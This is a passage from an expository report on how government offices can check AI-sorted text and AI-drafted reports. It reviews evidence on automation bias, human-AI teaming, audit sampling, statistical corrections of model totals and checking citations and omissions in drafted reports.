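Specialists may resist a model's suggestions better than online workers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested domain experts on tasks that resembled their own work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many of the other participants had little reason to review the advice properly.

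Radiologists are a troubling exception. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of an AI that was set up to give wrong advice on 12 of 40 cases. Wrong advice cut inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share for very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

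More recent experiments report much smaller effects, perhaps because participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then received AI advice and could revise their estimates. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a medically important threshold to the AI's side. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, which were about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon right answers more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

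*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it doesn't show whether the cadets would also have been better at noticing something the AI had left out.

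These studies tested professionals and trainees, but not analysts who sort text. Evidence on specialists doing that work still comes mainly from the ten people studied by Choi and colleagues and Akter and colleagues, who used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer errors, so following them does less harm, but there is no obvious reason why their answers would influence analysts less.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

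An office that adds a reviewer to a model wants the two together to do better than the model alone, but offices that add a model to an existing team often ask only whether it improves the team's results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many experiments, showed that these two questions can have opposite answers.

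A meta-analysis collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the meta-analysis expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average scores. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

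The comparison slightly understates how well the pairs did, because whichever of the person or the AI scores higher alone in an experiment will have done so partly by luck. That can't explain why the pairs' results depended on which was better alone. Pairs outscored the person by 0.46 when the person was the better of the two, but scored 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better.

Two tasks from a single research team illustrate the difference. In each, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. On their own, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, and with the AI's help they reached 90%. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with help, four points below the AI. The people identifying birds must have fixed at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 answers. The people judging hotel reviews changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than wrong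 answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

The kind of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better of the two by 0.27 on decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 on creative tasks, which had open-ended answers. The gain on creative tasks rested on only 34 results and might be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. By this definition, theme mapping is a decision task and drafting a report is a creative one. This gives some reason to expect more from an analyst who rewrites a draft than from one who ticks and unticks themes.

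Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, pairs fell short of the better of the person and the AI by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The confidence interval for the 0.35 estimate, from 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps with the earlier one, so the shortfall persists but hasn't clearly grown.

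The same team produced the update, so it is not an independent check. AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction, so *AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of reviewed AI output. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a separate AI agent checked 30 more. That agent found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but with a sample of only 30, up to about one paper in ten could still contain such errors.

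For government sorting, the relative skill of model and analyst probably matters more than the meta-analysis's average result. Software was more accurate than the ordinary manual process on every field of the US injury survey, and the meta-analysis suggests that letting people overrule the software in such a case would lower accuracy. Analysts may well improve on the model's answers when a field involves facts they know and the model lacks, such as which harbours have covered gangways. An office can tell which situation it is in only by testing its analysts and its model separately on the same items.

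Both meta-analyses also offer some support for dividing the work between people and AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 collection, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with better results than people alone, and than whichever of people or AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as exploratory because they tested many such factors and the experiments differed in other ways. At the ferry office, dividing the work would mean that the analyst looks for themes the model lacks instead of repeating its judgement on every report.

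### Remedies and what they cost

Asking analysts to answer before they see the model's output is the best-supported remedy for anchoring. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that such "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance. Answering first also preserves an independent answer to compare with the model's. In *WhoSaidIt*, that comparison showed that annotators had missed a clue to a speaker's diet in an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian".

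Analysts who answer before seeing the model's suggestions lose the time the suggestions would have saved, and estimates of that time vary widely. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people took about 50% longer to label emotions in short texts from scratch than to check a model's labels. At that rate, if checking the ferry office's 4,000 reports takes 20 seconds each, or about 22 hours in total, answering first would take about 33 hours. The policy experts in *The LLM Effect* worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, so answering first would have slowed them down more. The school-plan analysts and the New York workers saved no time with suggestions, so answering first might have added almost no time to their work.

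Having analysts answer independently first protects their final answer only if they don't then abandon the first one too readily. The pathologists who switched to the AI's answer after giving their own made their answers slightly worse overall. An office could keep both answers and send disagreements to a second analyst, though each would then need another reading.

Hiding the model's output on only some reports adds less work than hiding it on all of them. If analysts labelled 400 of the 4,000 reports blind, and each report took 30 seconds instead of 20, the extra work would take just over an hour. The blind labels would show how far the model's suggestions were shifting the analysts' answers. Analysts would still see the model's themes on the other 3,600 reports, so the model could still influence those answers.

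Asking analysts for reasons might help, but none of these experiments tested it. The closest evidence comes from Beck and colleagues, who required half of their participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This made rejecting an answer more work than accepting it, which took one click, and these participants rejected fewer answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as evidence of automation bias. These participants did miss more errors, but they also made fewer false corrections, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. In a fuller statistical model, the requirement didn't change accuracy.

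Having to justify changes could even help when the model is accurate, since analysts can then introduce more errors than they fix, but it would do harm when the model is weak. An office that wants reasons without favoring the model's answer would have to ask for them when analysts accept an answer too, which would add time to every item.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that a model's explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A quotation from the ferry report beside each assigned theme would help the analyst check quickly whether the theme is wrong, but it would not help them find a missing theme, which would have no quotation. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect, while the 2026 update found that human-AI pairs improved more on people working alone when the AI gave an explanation.

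In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy. A larger bonus might work, since this one was small and most people could expect to miss it. But a bonus can't give people the knowledge that the hardest tables required, and an office that wanted to reward accuracy would first have to pay for reference labels to measure it.

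Warnings are easy to add, but the school-plan study suggests that they do little on their own, since the warned analysts agreed with the model almost as often as the others did. More time would probably help somewhat. In the emissions experiment, people who spent longer on the task were more accurate and missed fewer errors once the researchers adjusted for other differences. They also made more false corrections, so longer reviews are more worthwhile where the model is weak.

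## Choosing what to check, and correcting totals from a sample

An office that can't review everything its model has sorted has to decide which items its analysts will read. They can read the items most likely to be wrong, to correct as many errors as possible, but those items are usually a poor sample for estimating how far off the office's totals are. A random audit corrects fewer errors but allows that estimate.

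### Repairing errors and estimating them

Suppose a model sorts 10,000 items and gets 1,500 of them (15%) wrong. Analysts have time to check 1,000. They fix 60% of the errors in those items and, for simplicity, never make a correct answer wrong. If the office picks the 1,000 items at random, they will contain about 150 errors. The analysts will fix about 90 of those, leaving about 1,410 items wrong, an error rate of about 14.1%.

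If the office can instead pick out 1,000 items of which half are wrong, the same amount of work fixes 300 errors and the error rate falls to 12%. Even if all 1,000 were wrong, the rate would be 9%, because the analysts would miss 400 of those errors and never see the 500 in the unchecked items.

Half of the selected items are wrong, compared with about 11% of the 9,000 that nobody checked, so an office that treated the selected items as typical would greatly overestimate its model's error rate. A random audit gives roughly the correct overall rate of 15%, provided that analysts label the items blind.

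Correcting only some errors can even make a total less accurate. The ferry office's total of 400 crew fatigue reports was right only because 100 missed cases cancelled out 100 wrongly labelled ones. Analysts who check only the reports labelled "crew fatigue" might remove the label from 60 of the wrongly labelled ones. The office would then have 60 more correct records, but its total would fall from the correct 400 to 340.

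### Choosing items by the model's confidence

Reviewers can look for likely errors by checking the items on which the model is least confident. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a similar rule to decide which injury reports to have people code.

The method depends on how the confidence scores rank the answers, so it can work even when the scores themselves are badly wrong. A model that reports 99% confidence in all its right answers and 97% in all its wrong ones is far too confident in its wrong answers, but an office could still find every error by checking everything below 98%. The scores from the Department for Transport's consultation tool did not rank answers usefully.

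Even a useful ranking doesn't help analysts find the errors a model makes with high confidence. If the ferry office's model has no battery theme and confidently files every e-bike fire under "engine-room fires", those reports will be near the top of the ranking, and analysts who start from the bottom won't reach them.

Offices that train their own sorting software can also select documents for people to label in order to improve the software. *Human-in-the-loop Technical Document Annotation* (Fung, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that recommends which document a person should label next and learns from each answer, a method called active learning. The researchers built it for material such as guidance on how towns should plan for natural hazards. They report that the software starts to label the remaining documents accurately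 once a person has labelled at least 30. This can save a good deal of reading, but the labelled documents can't also serve as a random audit, because the software chose them to improve its own labelling.

### Choosing items on which models disagree

An office can also run two or more models on the same items and check the ones where the models disagree. If an item has only one right answer, a disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, because they can make the same mistake.

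Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often that happens. They compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a second set of questions, most of which had 10 options, 349 models were compared, and those that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

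Suppose two models each get 1,500 of the 10,000 items wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 225 items. But some items are hard for any model, so suppose both are wrong on 1,000 and give the same wrong answer on 600 of those. The models will then disagree on 1,400 items, and the first model will be wrong on 900 of them, or 64%, so the disagreements are well worth sending to analysts. But analysts who read only the disagreements will miss the first model's other 600 errors, 40% of its total, because the second model gives the same wrong answers on those items.

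Buying the second model from another company only partly avoids shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but one model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers controlled for company and size. As models improve, disagreement between them may therefore flag a smaller share of the remaining errors.

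The same problem affects offices that use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading weaker models overstated their accuracy, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Shared errors also limit majority votes, such as the one the Department for Transport's tool takes among its models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine in ten of those the vote got wrong. A person who checked every dissenting answer could therefore have corrected most of the vote's mistakes, although 15 models may produce a great many dissenting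 answers.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Legal questions and forecasts differ greatly from incident reports, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But the results are consistent, and they give an office good reason to test a sample of the items on which its models agree.

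### Four models and one set of public comments

The test closest to government text-sorting is *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), in which four models sorted 1,260 public comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium.

In the first part, each model decided whether a comment supported or opposed the rule and chose its own word or two to describe the comment's main argument. In the second, the models chose from 17 categories that nutrition researchers had developed for the same comments. The study ran each task several times and used each model's most frequent answer.

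| | Models' own themes | Experts' 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four models agree | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The first column probably exaggerates the differences. Najera and colleagues used software to group labels with similar meanings, but they count one comment as a deep disagreement even though its labels included "Reduced Access", "Food Access" and "Access Concerns". An official would hardly see those as different readings of the comment.

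The disagreement in the second column is harder to dismiss, because all four models had the same list. Part of it may come from the instruction to choose only the main argument. A shopkeeper who complains about both spoiled vegetables and lack of shelf space makes two arguments, and models can reasonably pick different ones. A tool that can assign several themes to an item, as Consult does, would avoid some of these conflicts.

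On 150 comments that people had labelled, all four models correctly identified support or opposition 91% to 93% of the time when they used the experts' categories, but their accuracy on themes ranged from 41% to 70%. An office that tested only the easier task, identifying support or opposition, would have thought the four models equally good.

Najera and colleagues propose that agencies have people read the comments on which models disagree. In their view, disagreement often means that a comment has more than one reasonable reading, and is not mainly a sign of error. They think an agency should know about such comments before it summarises what the public said. Their view seems right for comments on a proposed rule, but less so for reports of plain fact.

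The method needs narrowing if it is to save much time. With the experts' categories, the models disagreed in some way on 883 of the 1,260 comments, so analysts would still have to read 70% of them. Reading only those with three or more themes or a dispute over support would reduce the number to 266. The main results don't include how often the models were wrong when all four agreed, and an office would need to know that before leaving those comments unread.

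The researchers also tested what happens when a person sees several models' answers after giving her own. One annotator labelled 40 comments without seeing the models' labels, then saw those labels with supporting quotations and could revise hers. She changed 21 of the 40. In 12 cases her new label matched one a model had already given, and in nine it was a new reading. The models' labels evidently prompted her to think again and not merely to copy. But the study had no independent standard for judging whether the changes were improvements, and some may not have been. One comment was about families who couldn't afford healthy food. She broadened its label from the health of "less-affluent people" to the health of the population, which seems further from what the comment said.

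About 475 of the 1,260 comments were near-copies of one of nine campaign letters, which also suggests a simpler way to choose what to check. An analyst could check one copy of each letter and apply the result to the rest. This could settle more than a third of the collection in a few minutes, though she would still have to look for anything individual senders had added.

### Correcting a total from a random audit

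None of these selection methods shows an office how many items actually carry a theme. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method for such estimates, which combines a model's labels for a large collection with people's labels for a small random sample. For a simple share or average, the method is a version of the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used.

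The derivation is short. Whatever the true share of items with a theme may be, it is always the case that

true share = model's share − (model's share − true share)

The office knows the model's share, because the model has labelled every item. The part in brackets is the model's average error, which the office doesn't know but can estimate. Analysts label a random audit, and each audited item scores +1 if the model wrongly assigned the theme, −1 if it wrongly left the theme out, and 0 if it was right. The average of those scores estimates the part in brackets, so

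corrected share = model's share over all items − model's average error in the audit

Suppose the model assigns a theme to 24% of 10,000 items. The office has drawn another 500 items at random from the same collection for analysts to label blind. The model assigns the theme to 125 of the 500, and the analysts assign it to 95. The difference of 30 is the model's 40 false positives minus its 10 false negatives. The model's average error is therefore 30 / 500, or 6 percentage points, and subtracting this from 24% gives a corrected share of 18%.

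The office could have ignored the model and used the share of audited items to which analysts assigned the theme, which is 95 / 500, or 19%. This differs from the corrected estimate because, by chance, the model assigns the theme to a slightly larger share of the audit (25%) than of the main collection (24%). The corrected estimate adjusts for that difference.

It is also more precise. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

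√(variance of the errors / 500 + variance of the model's labels / 10,000)

The variance is 0.0964 for the errors and 0.1824 for the model's labels, so the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 1.5 percentage points. The standard error for the audit alone is √(0.1539 / 500), or about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 15.2% to 20.8% with the correction and from 15.6% to 22.4% without it. An office that ignored the model would have to audit about 730 items instead of 500 to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

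The derivation doesn't require the model to be accurate. An inaccurate model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In this example, the model disagreed with the analysts on 10% of the audited items. If it had disagreed on more than about 15%, the estimate would have been less precise than one based on the audit alone, and the office should then give the model's labels less weight or none.

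The audited items have to be chosen at random, and the office can't have used them to improve the model. If analysts rewrite the themes or the prompt until the model does well on those 500 items, it will probably do better on them than on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small.

Few of the published examples involve government monitoring, but *PPI++* (2023), a paper on a more efficient version of the method, estimates the rate of deforestation in the Amazon. The estimate combines a model's predictions from satellite images with observations of whether randomly sampled regions had lost forest, using 1,596 regions in all.

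A random audit works poorly for rare themes. If the ferry office audits 400 of its 4,000 reports, about six will concern overheated batteries. If the model has missed every battery report, its labels don't help, and the office must estimate the total from those six. The confidence interval would run from about 20 battery reports to more than 100. The audit would reveal a problem the office didn't know about, but the estimate would be too imprecise to show whether the problem is growing.

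### When the audit itself is wrong

The correction treats the analysts' labels as the truth, but analysts who can see the model's answers will tend to leave some of its errors in place. Suppose they review the 500 items with those answers on screen and miss half of each kind of error. They remove 20 of the 40 false positives and add the theme to 5 of the 10 items where the model missed it, so they count 110 items with the theme instead of 95. The model's average error appears to be 15 / 500, or 3 points, and the "corrected" share is 21%.

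The standard error also falls, to about 1.1 points, because the analysts have recorded fewer errors and the model looks more consistent. The resulting interval, 18.9% to 23.1%, doesn't include 18%, the best estimate from the blind audit. If the analysts had approved everything, the office would have published the model's own 24% with an interval of less than one point either side. A careless audit therefore gives a wrong answer that looks more certain than the answer from a careful audit.

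Blind labels can be wrong too. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, studied audits in which the coders make mistakes. Williams works at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the tests used simulated data and Wikipedia comments, not the bureau's injury reports. In the simulations, two coders labelled a tenth of 50,000 items. When the researchers treated the coders' combined label as the truth, the estimated share was off by less than one percentage point on average, because most of the coders' mistakes cancelled out. But the 95% confidence intervals contained the true share only 43% to 82% of the time, depending on how noisy the labels were.

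The results were much worse when the researchers estimated how a label was related to another variable, as an office would to find out whether fatigue is more common on night crossings. The estimates were far too low, and none of the intervals contained the true value. Combining two coders' answers didn't solve the problem, because both tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items.

Chew and Williams propose checking the audit with a second, smaller one. An expert decides the right label for some of the audited items. The office uses those decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's total. The expert should see more of the items on which the coders disagreed, but must also see some on which they agreed, or the office will miss the mistakes the coders share. In the settings Chew and Williams studied, auditing 10% to 20% of the items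 and having an expert judge 10% to 25% of those worked well. For 10,000 items at the low end, that means 1,000 for the coders and 100 for the expert.

Under favourable and realistic conditions, this method gave more precise estimates than using the expert's labels alone. When the coders' labels were very noisy, it made almost no difference. Any consistent mistake by the expert also carries over into the estimates.

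### Targeted checks that still support a total

An office can combine hunting for errors with measuring them. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, that lets analysts check some kinds of items more often than others. The office must know each item's chance of being checked, and no item's chance can be zero. When every item has the same chance and the office wants only a simple share, the method does much the same as the correction above.

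Each checked item is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being drawn. Suppose two models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 items, and the office draws 300 of those at random and 200 from the other 9,000. Each checked item in the first group stands for 3.3 items, and each in the second stands for 45. If the first model overcounts a theme by 90 among the 300 and by two among the 200, its estimated overcount across all 10,000 items is 90 × 3.3 + 2 × 45, or about 390. Subtracting that from the model's total of 2,400 gives 2,010 items, or 20.1% of the 10,000.

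An office that forgot the weights would have treated 92 surplus cases in 500 checks as an average error of 18.4 points and cut the share from 24% to 5.6%. If an office checked none of the items on which the models agreed, it could not learn about their shared mistakes, and no statistical method could make up for that.

This flexibility can make the estimate quite unstable, because a single error found in the rarely checked group moves the total by 45 items. If accurate totals matter most, the office should check more of the items on which the models agree.

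A simpler plan is to split the work. In the example of 10,000 items with 1,500 errors, the office could check 500 items from the group in which half are wrong and 500 in a random audit. With the same 60% detection rate, analysts would fix about 195 errors and leave an error rate of about 13%, compared with 12% if they checked only suspect items. Knowing how wrong the totals are seems worth an error rate one percentage point higher.

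Egami and colleagues tested their method on 17 sets of social science texts, using 100 human labels for each set. On a set about misinformation, the model labeled 78% of the texts correctly. The share estimated from its labels alone was off by nine percentage points, and the confidence interval almost never contained the true share. The corrected share was right on average, and its interval contained the true share 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone.

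The correction doesn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth. On a set of texts about emotions, the uncorrected shares were only about two points off. Their typical error rose from 2.9 points to 3.2 after correction, because using 100 labels added slightly more random variation than the bias it removed. The uncorrected intervals were still unreliable, containing the truth only 67% of the time. An office with a small audit may therefore get a more accurate account of its uncertainty from the correction, but not a better estimate. The model in these tests was also old, and a better one would leave less bias to remove.

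### Correcting by known error rates

An older way to correct a total uses the model's error rates directly. The share of items to which a model assigns a theme is made up of the real cases it finds and the false alarms it raises. If the model's recall is *r* and it wrongly assigns the theme to a share *w* of the items that lack it, then

true share = (model's share − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

In the audit of 500, the model found 85 of the 95 real cases, so *r* is 0.895. It wrongly assigned the theme to 40 of the other 405 items, so *w* is 0.099. The corrected share is (0.24 − 0.099) / (0.895 − 0.099), or 17.7%, close to the 18% from the other method. The ferry office used this formula with no false alarms when it divided 300 fatigue reports by a recall of 0.75 to get 400.

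An office can measure the error rates once and use them in the formula for years only if the rates stay the same, and they often won't. Suppose the office applies last year's rates, but crews have since started to write clearer reports and the true rate of false alarms has dropped from 9.9% to 5%. The formula would give 17.7%, when the right answer is 22.5%. The rates can also differ between groups. If the model misses more cases of fatigue in short reports, and one harbour's crews write short reports, a single recall figure will make that harbour look safer than it is.

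Egami and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier corrections, one of which dates from a 1970 study of medical screening. Those corrections require the office to describe the errors correctly, whereas prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning require only randomly chosen checks, with each item's chance of selection known. An office that draws a fresh audit each quarter can use either of these methods or the error-rate formula to estimate a simple total. An office that relies on an old test can use only the formula, and must assume that the error rates have not changed since the test.

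### False findings from uncorrected labels

Officials often want to compare groups or periods as well as count themes, and labelling errors can easily create a false difference or hide a real one. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a model's labels were right 90% of the time. When they used those labels to estimate the relationship between a theme and other variables, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

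In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's, and compared each conclusion with the one drawn from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small models about half the time. The models' labels more often hid a real difference than produced a false one. The rate of wrong conclusions ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology.

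The risk was greatest when the evidence was closest to the usual threshold for statistical significance, with error rates approaching 70%. The risk was lower for large differences. If fatigue appears in 30% of reports from night crossings and 10% of those from day crossings, a moderately accurate model will probably show the gap. If the figures are 12% and 10%, the model's errors could easily determine the result.

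Careful wording of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in these risks, and the model's accuracy explained only 8%. An office therefore can't assume that a good F1 score makes its comparisons reliable.

Researchers found fewer false differences when they used human labels alone than when they mixed them with model labels without a correction. With only 100 human labels, they found a difference that didn't exist about 10% of the time. With the uncorrected mix, this happened 30% to 40% of the time, even with 100,000 model labels. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning brought the rate down to the intended level, but raised the share of real differences that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points.

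This is consistent with the more favourable results of Egami and colleagues. A small audit contains limited information, so the corrected intervals are wide and many real differences fall within the margin of error. Estimates from uncorrected labels show more of those differences only because their intervals are too narrow, and for the same reason they also show differences that don't exist. For a safety office, a missed difference can be the more dangerous mistake, so it should enlarge the audit rather than treat "no significant difference" in a corrected estimate as evidence that two fleets are equally safe.

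Baumann and colleagues also tested deliberate manipulation. By choosing among the models and a handful of rephrased prompts, they could produce a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and reverse the direction of the difference for 68% of those with one. Such an analysis would be almost impossible to tell from an honest one afterwards. Officials could do the same by accident if they kept adjusting the prompt until the totals looked plausible. An office can guard against this by fixing the model, the prompt and the themes before anyone sees the totals, and only then drawing the audit sample.

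## Checking the written report: claims, sources and omissions

An office with accurate totals can still publish an inaccurate report, because the person or model writing it adds names, causes and comparisons that appear in no table. Most of the evidence on how to check these additions comes from reports on wars and disasters, written from news and relief documents, and from two official reports that contained errors, one on a welfare system and one on policing a football match.

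### Why prose is harder to check than labels

*SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that drafts situation reports for intelligence analysts from news stories. One of its summaries, about a Russian missile attack on the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, contains the words "Nine people were killed, including a 15-year old girl, Kyrylo Tymoshenko". Tymoshenko was a male official in the Ukrainian president's office, and the news story had probably quoted him on the number of deaths. The model seems to have dropped a word such as "said" and so listed him as a victim. The paper presents the summary as an example of useful tactical information and doesn't mention the mistake.

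An analyst who reviews a label only has to decide whether the theme fits the report. But a sentence can contain several claims from different sources, and a reader who recognises the first as true may not check the second. The Dnipro sentence reads smoothly, and most of it may well be right.

A report with many claims is also likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a report with 100 claims has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. One invented cause can lead an office to work on the wrong problem, whereas a few wrong labels among 4,000 hardly change a total.

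Omissions are even harder to catch. In theme mapping, an analyst can go through the list of themes that the model didn't tick. A draft report has no such list, so she can confirm that every sentence in it is correct and still not know that it leaves out the battery fires.

### Checking claim by claim

Suppose the ferry office's model drafts the sentence "Crew fatigue caused 400 incidents this quarter, mostly on night crossings, so managers have changed the rota." An analyst can split it into separate claims, trace each to a source and check whether the source supports it.

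| Claim | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 incidents involved fatigue | Total corrected from the audit | Supported, but only as an estimate |
| Fatigue caused them | Incident reports | Not supported, because the theme records only that crews mentioned fatigue |
| Most were on night crossings | Times on the 300 reports labelled "crew fatigue" | Partly supported, because 190 were at night but the model missed about 100 others |
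| Managers changed the rota | None among the 4,000 reports | No source |
| They did so because of fatigue | None | No source |

After finding a source, a reviewer still has to check that it supports the claim, because even a real and relevant source may not. The source can also be wrong. Gangi Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't assess the credibility of the news stories it uses, so an accurate summary of a false story would pass every test in the table.

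Last, the analyst works in the other direction, reading a random sample of the original reports and checking whether the draft covers what matters in them. She would need to read about 200 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the battery reports.

At two minutes per claim, checking a report with 200 claims would take nearly seven hours. An office without that much time could check every number, name, quotation and causal claim that a decision depends on, and a random sample of the remaining claims. The same procedure works whether a person or an AI wrote the draft, and would suit a report like the intelligence report the CIA is said to have produced without human involvement.

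### Writing the questions before reading the draft

In *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, Mayfield, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed ARGUE, a framework that tests for omissions as well as errors. TREC, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's series of evaluations for search technology, has since used the framework. People first write the questions that a good report on the topic should answer, along with the right answers. Each question with its answers is called a "nugget".

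A judge then checks whether the cited documents support each sentence and whether the sentence correctly answers one of the questions. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) explains that a sentence repeating an earlier point needs no new citation, and that a report can get credit for correctly stating that the documents don't answer a question. The second rule is useful because it rewards a model for reporting a gap instead of guessing.

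The framework scores support and coverage separately. If 17 of the 20 sentences in the ferry office's draft are supported by their sources, and the draft correctly answers seven of ten questions, it scores 0.85 for support and 0.7 for coverage. A draft with a single well-sourced sentence about gangway falls could score 1 for support but only 0.1 for coverage, so neither score is enough alone.

Automated systems can do well on these tests. The *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) covers 51 sets of reports that systems from four teams produced from Chinese, Persian and Russian documents. The best scored close to 0.9 on the main measure.

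Rules that suit a contest between systems can be too lenient for a safety office. In the contest described in the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), a report earned full credit for a question if it gave any one of the accepted answers. Under that rule, a ferry report that named one of three harbours with battery fires would score as well as one that named all three.

People judged most of the shorter reports in that contest, and a language model judged the longer ones against questions people had prepared. According to *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), an automated version of ARGUE ranked systems in much the same order as human judges did, but it too relied on people's questions. An automated judge can also rank systems well while misjudging some sentences, because its mistakes can average out over many reports, but an analyst signing off one report needs the individual judgements to be right.

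An office can use the central idea without the scoring. Before opening the draft, an analyst writes down 10 or 20 questions it should answer, drawing on her own knowledge and a random sample of the source material. Questions written after reading the draft would probably follow its choice of subjects, much as analysts who saw a model's list of topics tended to produce similar lists. Even with good questions, the check will miss omissions that nobody thought to ask about.

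### How often sources support the text

In a trial in early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission had its staff and the model Llama 2 each summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who didn't know that some summaries were AI-generated gave the human ones 81% of the available marks and the model's 47%. Llama 2 is now several generations old, so the trial is mainly of historical interest. The newer studies discussed here compare automated systems with each other or check their citations, and don't show whether current models summarise as well as officials.

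The most detailed check of citations comes from humanitarian work, where agencies write frequent situation reports during floods, wars and other crises. In *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025) built a system that groups passages from relief documents and news by subject, writes questions about each group, and answers them with citations. They ran it on 1,117 documents about 13 events, including floods in Afghanistan, gang violence in Haiti and riots in the UK.

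Human annotators checked 130 of the answers, which contained 983 claims and 1,146 citations. The cited passages fully supported 76.4% of the claims (citation recall), and 76.3% of the individual citations fully supported their claim (citation precision). Almost a quarter of the claims therefore needed a better source, a correction or removal.

The paper is inconsistent about how many of those claims had at least partial support. Its table implies about 82%, which would leave about 174 claims with no support, while its text gives 86.6%, which would leave about 131.

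Unsupported claims aren't always false. Decostanzi and colleagues classed 4.5% of citations as "inferred", meaning the model had combined or interpreted passages to reach a claim that none of them made explicitly. Another 4.3% were unnecessary, 5.1% were incorrect and 3.0% involved invented content. An analyst can delete an unnecessary citation in seconds but may have to read several documents to judge an inference.

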